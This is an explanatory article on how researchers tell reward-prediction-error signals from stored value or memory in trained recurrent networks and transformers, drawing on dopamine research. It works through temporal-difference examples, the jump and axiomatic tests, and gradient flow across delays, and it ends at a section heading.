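# Persistent and transient activity in trained neural networks: telling reward-learning signals from stored representations

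## Units, activity over time, and two kinds of learning

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts its weights, the strengths of its connections, which usually stay fixed afterward. Its activity is everything it computes while handling a particular input, and this changes from moment to moment. To learn how a trained network does its task, researchers often record the activity of single components and sort them by how that activity changes over time. They tend to interpret activity that lasts through a waiting period as memory, or as a stored estimate of how much reward is coming. They tend to interpret a short burst at a surprising outcome as a reward prediction error, the gap between expected and actual reward that many learning algorithms use to correct themselves. Neuroscientists interpreted brain recordings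 this way long before anyone did so with artificial networks, and they still argue over these interpretations.

### Where a network can hold information

A unit is a component of a network whose activity a researcher measures, and the choice of component varies between studies. In a recurrent network it is usually one element of the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from step to step. In a language model it may be one coordinate of the vector that a layer computes for a word. It may also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite such vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. These features depend partly on the autoencoder's training, so two teams can find different units in the same model.

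A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current input $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Information from earlier steps can reach the present only through the hidden state. If the answer at step 60 depends on a cue at step 10, every hidden state in between has to carry some information about the cue, though different units may carry it at different steps. Plain recurrent networks do this badly. Each step multiplies the old state by a weight matrix and squashes the result, and keeping a number unchanged through fifty such steps takes very precise weights.

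The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that copies by default. Each unit has an internal cell $c_t$ and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate new content, and $\circ$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell's content appears in the unit's output. With the forget gate at 0.99 and the input gate shut, about 37 per cent of a stored number remains after 100 steps; with the forget gate at 0.9, almost none remains. The output gate can mislead researchers who classify units by their activity traces. A cell can hold a number through a long delay while its output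 gate keeps the output near zero, so a researcher who records only the output will see brief activity at the cue and again at the answer, but no sign of the stored number in between.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer computes two vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word), a key and a value, and stores them in the key-value cache. ("Value" here does not refer to reward.) When the layer processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws in a weighted mixture of the stored values. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) gives the standard description, in which the cache covers all past tokens at every layer. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer can also be written as a recurrent network, with a hidden state that gains one row per token and never has to overwrite anything.

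They also measured how much of the cache the models need by deleting the entry that received the least attention whenever the cache reached a set limit. On book-length text, one eighth of the full 4,096-token cache was enough to keep perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, within 0.4 points of the full model's. Answering questions about scientific papers required about half the cache. Much of what a transformer stores therefore adds little to ordinary prediction but matters when a task depends on a particular detail from much earlier in the text.

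*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the cache, which is the memory state, from the top-layer vector, which summarises the computation of the current step. This distinction matters for interpreting units because most recordings from language models are of vectors of the second kind. A fact can stay in the cache for thousands of tokens without being reflected in any unit's activity at the current token, until a later token attends to it. Conversely, a unit may stay active across a paragraph because the model retrieves the same information from the cache at each token, or because the text keeps repeating the cue.

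### The vocabulary, by way of a coffee order

Suppose a customer orders coffee, gets ticket 47, and waits. The wait is a delay period, the interval between an input and the moment it matters, during which no new relevant input arrives. Remembering the number requires persistent activity, which keeps carrying information after the input that caused it has gone. The level of activity can change, so a unit whose activity rises or falls during the delay can still be persistent. When the barista calls "47", the customer's brief surge of attention is transient activity, which appears at an event and soon returns to baseline.

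Value is the expected future reward from the current state or action. For the customer, it is roughly how good the rest of the visit is likely to be, and it rises as the queue shortens. A reward prediction error, also called a temporal-difference or TD error, is the reward received plus the new value estimate, minus the previous value estimate. A free biscuit produces a positive error, a broken coffee machine produces a negative one, and coffee that arrives exactly as expected produces none. If the barista calls the number sooner than the customer expected, the error is positive even though the customer has no coffee yet, because the value estimate has jumped.

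### Where the practice came from

The interpretation of delay activity as memory began with monkeys in delayed-response tasks, where the animal sees a cue, waits, and then acts on what it saw. In *Neuron activity related to short-term memory*, Alexander and Fuster (1971) recorded from the prefrontal cortex and a connected part of the thalamus. Most cells raised their firing during the cue or at the start of the delay, and some kept it up throughout the delay. These early recordings therefore already showed both brief and sustained activity, which they took as suggestive evidence about attention in short-term memory. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* describes how Fuster later separated neurons with brief activity at the cue or the response from neurons with sustained activity through the delay. The sustained activity appeared in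 correct trials and was missing in error trials, which provided much of the support for the memory interpretation. It was also missing in trials without reward, which is hard to explain if the activity is purely a memory signal and suggests that motivation may play a part.

Fuster himself came to a similar view. In a recollection printed in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity*, by the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang, he says that the sustained activity turned out to reflect other factors besides memory. Wang reports that only 5 to 10 per cent of recorded neurons fire at a steady rate through the delay, while others ramp up or down. He prefers to define persistent activity broadly, in contrast to transients that decay. Some neuroscientists think the brain can hold items with no firing at all, through short-lived changes at synapses. Wang accepts this for passive traces but not for working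 memory, which has to manipulate its contents. A transformer's cache is at least an artificial example of storage without ongoing activity.

Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018) argue in *Working Memory* that virtually all the evidence for persistent firing comes from averages over time and trials, and that single trials often show sparse bursts. If a neuron fires one 100-millisecond burst at a random moment during a two-second delay, its average over many trials is a flat plateau at a twentieth of the burst rate. Averaging a network's units over many runs can produce the same plateau even if each unit is active only briefly. The opposing companion paper, *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory* (2018), maintains that persistent prefrontal activity represents the remembered stimulus and determines performance, and that the rival models do not fit the recordings.

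The prediction-error interpretation comes from research on dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described a task in which a monkey touches a lever after a small light comes on and gets fruit juice. Early in training, the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Firing thus rose when the outcome was better than predicted, stayed the same when it was as predicted, and fell when it was worse, matching the sign of a prediction error. Schultz and his co-authors suggested two possible functions for the signal, changing synaptic weights and influencing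 the choice of action. The first has dominated since. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* explicitly calls reward prediction errors teaching signals.

Later recordings have weakened the link between dopamine bursts and reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes an experiment in which rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine responses to the second cue faded with repetition and returned when the experimenters swapped the pairings, although the surprise was purely sensory. Dopamine also sometimes climbs slowly instead of bursting, which seems odd for a prediction error because the animal could learn to predict a steady climb. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found such ramps in mice only when the gap between trials was short relative to the trial itself.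 Some researchers interpret the ramps as value, while others derive them from prediction error under extra assumptions about uncertainty. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) still rank the error hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, but acknowledge that it is "not without controversy".

### Learning in the weights and learning in the activity

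The dopamine theory in its usual form describes weight learning, which changes connection strengths. A network can also improve at a task while its weights stay fixed, because its hidden state or stored context changes as evidence comes in. This is activity-based learning. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the two as nested loops. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights over many tasks. This produces an inner loop that learns through changes in the network's activity and can keep learning after the weights are frozen.

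*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) uses a 1940s experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow to illustrate both timescales. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. They saw each pair six times, with left and right shuffled, before getting a new pair. Over many pairs, the monkeys learned to guess once, then stay with that object if it hid food or switch if it didn't. Within each new pair, they only had to learn which object hid the food. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a simulated version of the task, and with its weights frozen it also adapted to images that were not in its training data. In animals, the two kinds of learning may depend on different physical mechanisms. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites work by Hattori and colleagues in which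 learning across sessions relied on synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, and learning within a session relied on recurrent activity in the same region.

The two kinds of learning are clearly separate only while the weights are fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) covers only fixed-weight methods, because once a method updates parameters online, any improvement could be due to the updates instead of the context. Current language-model agents sometimes learn in both ways. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats context and weights as two channels of adaptation after deployment, and concludes that weight updates can refine how agents use the experience they have retained. In such agents, a researcher has to establish which channel changed before interpreting any unit.

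When a network's weights are frozen, no unit's activity can alter them, whatever its time course. A burst at an unexpected reward therefore cannot drive weight changes as dopamine does in the standard theory. If the burst is a learning signal at all, it must update an estimate that the network holds in its activity.

Suppose a slot machine has paid out on 3 of 5 pulls, and the sixth pull pays. A network could store the estimate 0.6, compute the error $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and add a sixth of that error to the estimate, which gives 0.667. Some unit would then burst at the payout and drive the update. Another network could store the counts 3 and 5, change them to 4 and 6, and divide, which also gives 0.667. The two networks would produce the same estimates and could make the same choices, but the second never computes a prediction error. Improvement within a task is therefore not evidence that a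 network has an error unit, nor is the lack of one evidence that it isn't learning.

### Three readings of a unit

A unit whose activity follows reward or value leaves the researcher with three readings:

- It drives an update. Its activity at one moment changes an estimate, in the weights or in the network's state, and without it the estimate would stay where it was.
- It stores information. Its activity keeps something available for later use: a value, a past action, or a cue that never had anything to do with reward.
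- It only correlates with an update or a store. It rises and falls along with one of them, and the network would learn and remember just as well without it.

The smell at the coffee counter is a correlate in this sense. It may get stronger as ticket 47 comes closer and the customer's expectation grows, but a customer who couldn't smell anything because of a heavy cold would expect the same coffee at the same time.

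We can't tell what a unit does just from whether its activity is brief or persistent. A burst at a payout might correct an estimate, occur as the network writes the payout into a cell whose output gate then closes, or mark the flash of the machine's lights. Persistent activity can also take part in an update. A unit that tracks how often the odds have been changing could stay active over a hundred pulls and set how far each new outcome moves the estimate.

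Interventions distinguish error units from stores better than the shape of their activity over time does, but not completely. A lesion, setting a unit to zero or to a fixed value, should leave learning and memory intact if the unit only correlates with them. But a lesion that lasts the whole task cannot separate a store from an error unit, because the estimate goes wrong when either is lost. Silencing the unit only between outcomes can help, because this should have no effect on a pure error unit but should erase the estimate if the unit stores it, unless other units hold copies.

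### Why the label matters

Much of the interest in such units comes from the larger claim that some trained networks contain a learning process of their own. The claim is meant to explain a behaviour described in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent with fixed parameters performs better on a new task as its context fills with experience of that task. The survey reports that researchers have hypothesised that the network runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally. It also gives a rival explanation for earlier networks that generalised poorly, in which the network identifies the training task that the new one most resembles and then acts as if it faced that task.

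Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed the related hypothesis that a recurrent agent's activity acts as a belief state, a running estimate of the hidden facts about its situation, including which task it faces. They reported several illustrative experiments in support. Updating a belief about the task still counts as activity-based learning, but it does not require a reward prediction error. In Harlow's task, the only hidden fact is which of two objects has the food. A unit that represents this fact will correlate almost perfectly with the value of choosing a given object, whichever side that object is on, so a regression could easily label it a value unit.

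The accounts lead to different predictions for unfamiliar tasks. A network with a general rule for revising estimates from reward should keep adapting, while a network that matches new tasks to old ones should settle on the nearest familiar task and keep making the same mistakes. Moeini and colleagues report that pretrained agents did nearly as well as standard algorithms on slot-machine problems with rewards designed to defeat the strategies that were best in pretraining, which is hard to explain by simple matching. They also say that nobody yet knows why recent networks generalise better than the early ones.

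## What theory predicts for value, error and memory signals

Temporal-difference learning predicts exactly how units that carry value or prediction error should behave. In a simple trial, value should last through the delay and error should be brief. The usual labels for persistent and transient activity come from this prediction. But a network can learn from reward without any unit that computes an error, and real error signals can rise for seconds. Two tests from dopamine research distinguish the signals better than their time course does.

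### One cue, one reward

Let $V(t)$ be the value estimate at step $t$ and $r(t)$ the reward at that step. The prediction error is

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t) - V(t-1)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a distant reward count for less than a near one. For example, a trial might have a cue at step 1, a reward of 1 at step 5 and nothing in between, with $\gamma = 0.9$. $V(0)$ is 0 because the cue comes at unpredictable moments, and $V(5)$ is 0 because nothing follows the reward.

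After learning, the value at step 4 is 1.0, because the reward is one step away. The value falls by a factor of 0.9 with each earlier step, to 0.9 at step 3, 0.81 at step 2 and 0.729 at the cue. The error at the cue is $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0$, or about 0.656. At step 2 the error is $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0$, and it stays at zero for the rest of the delay. At the reward it is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the reward does not arrive, the error is $-1$. In this textbook pattern, value is present throughout the delay, while error occurs only when something unexpected happens.

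Before learning, every value is zero and the only error is 1, at the reward. If each error corrects the previous step's value in full, the first trial sets $V(4)$ to 1. The second trial has no error at the reward but an error of 0.9 at step 4, which sets $V(3)$ to 0.9. The error moves back one step per trial and reaches the cue on the fifth, where it stays because nothing predicts the cue. With smaller corrections, the errors spread over several steps at once and the move takes longer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes this gradual propagation. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* counts the same shift in dopamine bursts among the most compelling evidence for the theory.

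Some formulas, including the one in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, label the same error with the earlier of the two time steps, so a researcher who compares it with unit activity in a network can easily be off by one step. Negative errors may also be hard to see. Dopamine neurons fire about 4 to 5 times a second at rest, according to *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, so their firing rate can't fall far when an expected reward is missing. A common kind of artificial unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If such a unit rests at zero, its output can't fall at all, and the network would need a separate unit to signal negative errors.

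Unlike value, a pure memory of the cue should hold steady or change in a way unrelated to reward. If the reward doubles, every value in the example doubles, but the memory should stay the same. In the single-cue trial, almost any lasting signal will look like value. For example, a timer that counts 1, 2, 3, 4 after the cue correlates with the four values at 0.999. To distinguish value from memory, a researcher has to vary the size of the reward while keeping the cue and delay the same, or use two different cues that predict the same reward. With two cues, a memory of which cue appeared should differ between them, while value should be the same.

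### Learning from reward with no error unit

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a simpler ancestor of temporal-difference learning that ignores timing within a trial. *Learning as Reinforcement* (2020) gives it as

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that goes into the estimate. Written this way, the rule seems to require a network to compute $r - V$ and send it somewhere. Multiplying out the bracket gives

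$$V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha r$$

and the error has disappeared. What remains is a leaky unit, which keeps a fixed fraction of its old activity at each step and adds a fraction of the reward.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a starting value of 0 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the error version computes errors of 1, 0.7 and $-0.51$, which give values of 0.3, 0.51 and 0.357. The leaky unit reaches the same values by keeping 70 per cent of its activity and adding 30 per cent of each reward. An LSTM cell does this if its forget gate is 0.7, its input gate is 0.3 and its candidate content equals the reward. The last value is also a weighted sum of past rewards, $0.3 \times (0.49 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1 + 0)$, in which recent rewards count for more. The network's estimates exactly match those of error-driven learning, even though none of its units bursts at a surprise.

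The same algebra works for temporal-difference learning if the full target, $r + \gamma V$ of the next state, replaces $r$. It also works in some more complicated cases, such as a network that learns faster from positive errors than from negative ones, when rewards are always 1 or 0 and the estimate lies in between. The error is then positive when the reward is 1 and negative when it is 0, so a gate that responds to the reward, rather than to the error, can set the learning rate.

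Cues that share a prediction are a harder case. Suppose a light already predicts a reward of 1, and a tone then comes on with the light before the same reward. If the network keeps a separate running average for each cue, the tone's value rises to 0.3 after one trial. The full Rescorla–Wagner rule subtracts the combined prediction of all the cues present, so the error is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the tone gains nothing. A network that behaves this way must somehow compare the reward with the combined prediction. This doesn't require an error unit either, because the tone's store can take a positive input from the reward and a negative input from the light's store. Behaviour can therefore show which rule a network follows, but not whether a single unit holds the error, because the rule can be spread over the network's connections.

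*Learning as Reinforcement* contains a comparable result for weight learning. In its scheme, connections change according to the relative timing of neurons' firing, and a reward neuron adds up its inputs, so it responds to predictions of reward as well as to reward. The resulting updates are statistically equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, even though that rule uses the difference between reward and predicted reward and the neuron signals their sum. Artificial networks usually learn their weights from gradients computed outside the units' ordinary activity, so they too can learn well without an error unit.

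### Brief value signals and slow error signals

The textbook pattern can also fail when a network does contain the signals. A unit could respond to the change in a stored value, $V(t) - V(t-1)$. In the leaky network, its activity after the three outcomes would be 0.3, 0.21 and $-0.153$, exactly 0.3 times the prediction error each time. In a regression, it would look like a perfect error unit. But it responds to an update that the leaky unit has already made, so it can't have caused that update.

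A hypothetical slow unit keeps nine tenths of its activity at each step and adds the new prediction error. In the cue-and-reward trial, its activity jumps to 0.656 at the cue and is still at 0.48 just before the reward. This looks like a fading memory of the cue, even though errors are the unit's only input. The table compares these units with the others in the same trial.

| What the unit carries | At the cue | During the delay | Reward arrives | Reward omitted |
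|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.729 | 0.81 rising to 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Change in value | 0.729 | 0.08 rising to 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| Leaky sum of errors | 0.656 | 0.59 falling to 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| Memory of the cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most of these units respond at the cue, so activity there does little to identify which one a researcher has found. Berke makes this point about dopamine in *What does dopamine mean?*, noting that when an unexpected cue predicts reward, the prediction of reward and the prediction error rise at the same moment. The units are easier to tell apart at the outcome. Change in value falls by the same amount whether or not the reward arrives, because nothing is left to expect in either case, while prediction error falls only when the reward is missing.

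A network can also represent a lasting value with many units that are each active only briefly. The temporal-difference model in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (2021) tracks time with units that each respond around one moment after the cue, and its value estimate rises as the expected time of reward approaches. Sorting such a network's units by how long they stay active would reveal no persistent units, although together they carry value across the delay. The units' responses overlap, so the value estimate is noisy and sometimes exceeds the total reward available.

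Recording methods also distort signals. Kim, Malik and colleagues recorded both the firing and the calcium signals of dopamine neurons in mice in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2019 preprint; revised version published in *Cell*, 2020). Firing climbed by only 1.9 spikes a second on average as the mice approached a reward, then burst strongly when the reward came. Calcium stays raised for seconds after a single spike, so when the researchers calculated the calcium signal that this firing should produce, the climb was more prominent and the burst less so. Averaging an artificial unit's activity over several steps would have the same effect.

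### Why errors can ramp

The climb fits poorly with the textbook pattern, in which the error stays at zero throughout the delay. But the error stays at zero only if the growth in value exactly cancels the discount, as in the worked trial, where value grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ at each step. If the four values were instead 0.06, 0.25, 0.56 and 1.0, value would rise more steeply near the reward. The errors at steps 2 to 4 would then be 0.165, 0.254 and 0.34, and a unit carrying them would ramp up as a value unit does.

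Ordinary learning should remove this ramp, because each positive error raises the value one step earlier. The ramp can therefore last only if something keeps the value curve too steep. Kim and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may explain this. When a moving scene keeps showing how close the reward is, uncertainty about the animal's position stays level or falls as the animal approaches. But when the animal has only its own sense of elapsed time, uncertainty grows, which may flatten the value curve near the reward and weaken the ramp.

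*Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function* proposes another explanation, in which the brain computes changes in value with a fast process that uses a model of the world, while a slower store of learned values lags behind. This theory predicts that ramps fade with learning. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* instead found ramps that grew steeper with learning in a navigation task, and a standard reinforcement-learning model reproduced them. The two papers might describe different stages of training, but they still make it hard to specify a single expected time course for a prediction error.

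*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reported a further complication: dopamine ramped up when the gaps between trials were short, but not when they were long. Its mice ran down a virtual hallway to a sugar reward and reached similar speeds just before it with short and long gaps, so running speed is unlikely to explain the difference. The dopamine response to the hallway's appearance was larger with long gaps. This fits the formula, because a long wait should lower the value just before the hallway appears. But the formula needs some further assumption to explain why the ramps were missing with long gaps. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the original prediction-error account is probably too simple.

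### The jump test

Kim and colleagues designed their experiment to tell a value signal from an error signal when theory predicts that both will ramp up. Mice stood on a wheel with their heads held still while a virtual corridor moved past at a constant speed, and got a drop of water near the end. On ordinary trials the dopamine signal climbed over the last three or four seconds. On some trials the scene jumped forward, from either far back or nearby, to a point 70 per cent of the way along the corridor. A value signal should step up to the same level after both jumps and continue climbing. An error signal tracks the change in value, so it should spike briefly, with a larger spike after the longer jump.

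The signal spiked, peaking at 2.25 times the top of the ordinary ramp after long jumps and 1.35 times after short ones. When the scene instead froze at the same point for five seconds, the signal fell to its resting level, then burst again when movement resumed. The pause is weaker evidence, since a mouse might decide the trial was over and stop expecting water, which would also lower value. Changing the speed avoids this problem. If value depends on distance from the water, it should reach the same peak however fast the mouse gets there, but the error should grow with speed because value changes faster. Doubling the speed raised the ramp, and halving it lowered the ramp.

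Kim and colleagues also had to rule out that the mice were merely startled. Larger rewards produced larger spikes at the jumps, and jumps had no such effect in mice that had not learned the task for reward. Of 18 individually recorded dopamine neurons, 14 responded more strongly to the long jump than at the same point in ordinary trials, whether their activity ramped up or down beforehand. The error model fitted the data better than the value model in all the manipulated conditions. The two models fitted ordinary trials about equally well, so more recordings of ordinary trials would probably not have distinguished them.

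A researcher can run the same test on a trained agent by editing its observations. In the worked trial, a jump from step 1 to step 4 gives an error of $0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.729 = 0.171$, and a jump from step 2 to step 4 gives 0.09. In both cases a value unit goes to 1.0, a memory of the cue stays the same, and a timer keeps counting. Freezing the observation at step 3 gives a slightly negative error, $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.09$, because waiting delays the reward. The test could therefore show that a ramping unit doesn't carry value, the cue or elapsed time.

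This test needs the same controls as the mouse version. The spike should grow with the size of the expected reward. Otherwise, it may only reflect an input that was absent from training. The agent's choices should also fit its new position, as the mice's licking did, since an agent that counts steps would ignore the jump. If an agent has no visible position to edit, replacing its hidden state with one from later in the trial is not a valid substitute, because this also overwrites the old value that an error unit has to compare with the new one.

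The jump test is poor at distinguishing a unit that tracks prediction error from one that tracks the change in stored value. Before the reward, the two signals differ only because of the discount, and both spike at a jump. In the worked trial, they can be told apart when the expected reward arrives, because the change in value is then $-1$ and the error is 0.

### The axiomatic test

Researchers usually look for an error signal by assuming a learning rule, computing the errors it predicts and searching for activity that correlates with them. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean object that if no correlation appears, the assumed learning rule may be wrong even though the activity does carry error. They also consider a correlation weak evidence, because other signals can produce it. When they simulated a published gambling experiment, the predicted error almost coincided with the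 reward, so activity that merely followed the reward would have passed the test. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, a recent study, adds that different learning models often yield highly correlated errors and that neural signals need not be proportional to the error.

Their alternative, first set out by Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, asks what any prediction-error signal must do, whatever the learning rule. Write $s(z, p)$ for a unit's activity when outcome $z$ comes out of gamble $p$. The signal counts as a prediction error if each outcome and each gamble has some reward value, if activity rises with the value of the outcome and falls with the value of the gamble, and if activity is always the same when the two are equal. Nobody has to measure those values in advance. If they exist, the activity must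 satisfy three axioms:

- **Coherent prize dominance.** If winning produces more activity than losing in one gamble, it does so in every gamble where both can happen: $s(z,p) > s(z',p)$ implies $s(z,p') > s(z',p')$.
- **Coherent lottery dominance.** If a win produces more activity when it comes from gamble $p$ than from gamble $p'$, so does a loss: $s(z,p) > s(z,p')$ implies $s(z',p) > s(z',p')$.
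- **No surprise equivalence.** Every outcome that was certain beforehand produces the same activity: $s(z, e_z) = s(z', e_{z'})$, where $e_z$ is a gamble that always pays $z$.

With only two possible outcomes, these axioms are also sufficient, so activity that satisfies them behaves like some prediction error. With more outcomes, the test needs additional conditions. The table applies the test to four candidate signals, for a win worth 1, a loss worth 0 and an expectation equal to the chance of winning. The updated estimate is the output of the leaky unit with $\alpha = 0.3$.

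| Signal | Win, 25% chance | Loss, 25% chance | Win, 75% chance | Loss, 75% chance | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Updated estimate | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.525 | 1 | 0 |

Only the prediction error satisfies all three axioms. The size of the surprise, often called salience, violates both dominance axioms, because a win produces more activity than a loss when the chance of winning is 25 per cent and less when it is 75 per cent. Reward violates the axiom of no surprise equivalence, since a certain win and a certain loss produce different activity. The updated estimate violates it too, so the test can distinguish a prediction error from a stored value that jumps when rewards arrive.

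Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, applied the axioms to human brain activity. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied them, but activity in the anterior insula did not. No prediction-error model can therefore account for the insula's activity, whatever learning rule the model assumes. A correlation with one model's errors could not have ruled out all such models. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula may respond to salience instead.

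Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, used the test to find out when an error signal appears. Seventeen people chose between gambles for real money while the researchers recorded magnetic fields and electrical activity at the scalp. About 200 milliseconds after the outcome, one magnetic signal distinguished wins from losses and another followed the probability of the outcome. A signal that combined the two as the axioms require appeared only at about 320 milliseconds. The electrical recordings showed a strong difference between wins and losses, which many researchers would interpret as prediction error, but the separate win and loss signals failed the test. A researcher who subtracts a network's average activity after losses from its average after wins could also mistake the difference for a prediction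 error.

The test suits artificial networks in one respect, because a researcher can copy a network's hidden state just before the outcome and run it forward twice, once with a win and once with a loss, which is impossible with a person. The expectation is identical in both runs, so the researcher doesn't need a model to estimate it. Outcomes that the network treats as certain are harder to arrange. If an agent trained only on odds between 10 and 90 per cent, it may never treat any outcome as certain, and a real error unit would then seem to fail the condition called "no surprise equivalence", which requires the same response to every fully expected outcome. The researcher also has to decide how large a difference to allow, because two activations in a trained network will rarely match exactly.

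A unit that fails these tests under proper controls doesn't carry a prediction error in that task, however brief its activity. Passing is weaker evidence, because the unit that tracks the leaky store's changes, with activity of $0.3(r - V)$, satisfies all the axioms without doing any of the updating. Only an intervention can show that the update doesn't depend on it. Suppose the estimate is 0.51, the next pull gives no reward, and the researcher holds the suspected error unit at zero for that step. The update depended on the unit if the estimate stays at 0.51, and happened without it if the estimate still falls to 0.357.

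## The error signal used in training and how far it reaches across a delay

Most networks whose units researchers study were trained by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and its gradient gives how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the learning signal for these weights, even in reinforcement learning, where the loss may include a TD error. When an output depends on a much earlier input, the gradient has to reach back across the delay between them, and whether it can depends largely on how the network's activity behaves during the delay.

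### One factor per step

Backpropagation through time is the usual way to compute this gradient in a recurrent network. *A Taxonomy of Recurrent Learning Rules* (2022) describes it as the chain rule applied to the network unrolled in time, so that each step becomes a layer. The network first runs forward while the training program stores its hidden states. The program then works from the last step back to the first, calculating how a small change to each state would have affected the loss. The effect of an early state $h_k$ on a late state $h_T$ is a product with one factor per step:

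$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{k+1}, \qquad J_j = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}$$

Each $J_j$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of the sensitivities of every unit at step $j$ to every unit at the step before.

With a single unit, each Jacobian is a number. Suppose a unit multiplies its activity by $a$ at each step, receives a cue of 1 through an input weight of 1, and should output 1 after 100 steps, with a loss of half the squared error. If $a = 0.95$, about 0.006 of the cue remains at the end. The output error is $-0.994$, but the gradient for the input weight is only $-0.994 \times 0.006$, or about $-0.006$. If $a = 0.99$, about 0.37 of the cue remains and the gradient is about $-0.23$, roughly 40 times as large, even though the output is closer to correct. If $a = 1.05$, the cue grows by a factor of about 131, so both the activity and the gradient explode.

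In a larger network, the gradient can vanish in some directions and survive in others. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) shows that in a linear network, the contribution of distant steps vanishes if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1 in size. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one direction. Units that squash their inputs usually shrink the gradient further, because the Jacobian includes the slope of the squashing function, which is close to zero for a unit near its maximum.

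The LSTM helps with training as well as with memory because a forget gate that keeps 37 per cent of a stored number also lets 37 per cent of the gradient through along the cell's direct path. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) similarly argues that memory cells make errors easier to backpropagate because they make information easier to store.

### Learning to hold a memory

The unit's persistence, $a$, is a weight that training can change. The network uses it at each of the 100 steps, and its gradient is the output error times $100a^{99}$. Training can therefore lengthen the unit's memory only if the unit already retains a little of its signal across the delay. At $a = 0.5$ the gradient is about $-10^{-28}$, so training would never lengthen the memory. At $a = 0.95$ it is $-0.62$, which is enough to push $a$ upward.

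When $a$ is close to 1, an update can overshoot. At $a = 0.99$ the gradient is $-23$, so a learning rate of 0.01 would move $a$ to about 1.22 in one update. The output after 100 steps would then be in the hundreds of millions. Training programs often cap the size of the gradient to prevent such jumps.

*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) offers a theory of how linear networks learn to add up a noisy input over time. It shows that if the recurrent weights start small, training can be described by following a single eigenvalue that separates from the others and creates the long timescale. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied how the delay limits the learning rate. In a simplified model that remembers by passing slowly through part of its state space, the largest workable learning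 rate is inversely proportional to the delay raised to a power between 4 and 5. Doubling the delay therefore cuts this rate by a factor of 16 to 32. They also trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks to test their predictions.

### Which kinds of persistence carry a gradient

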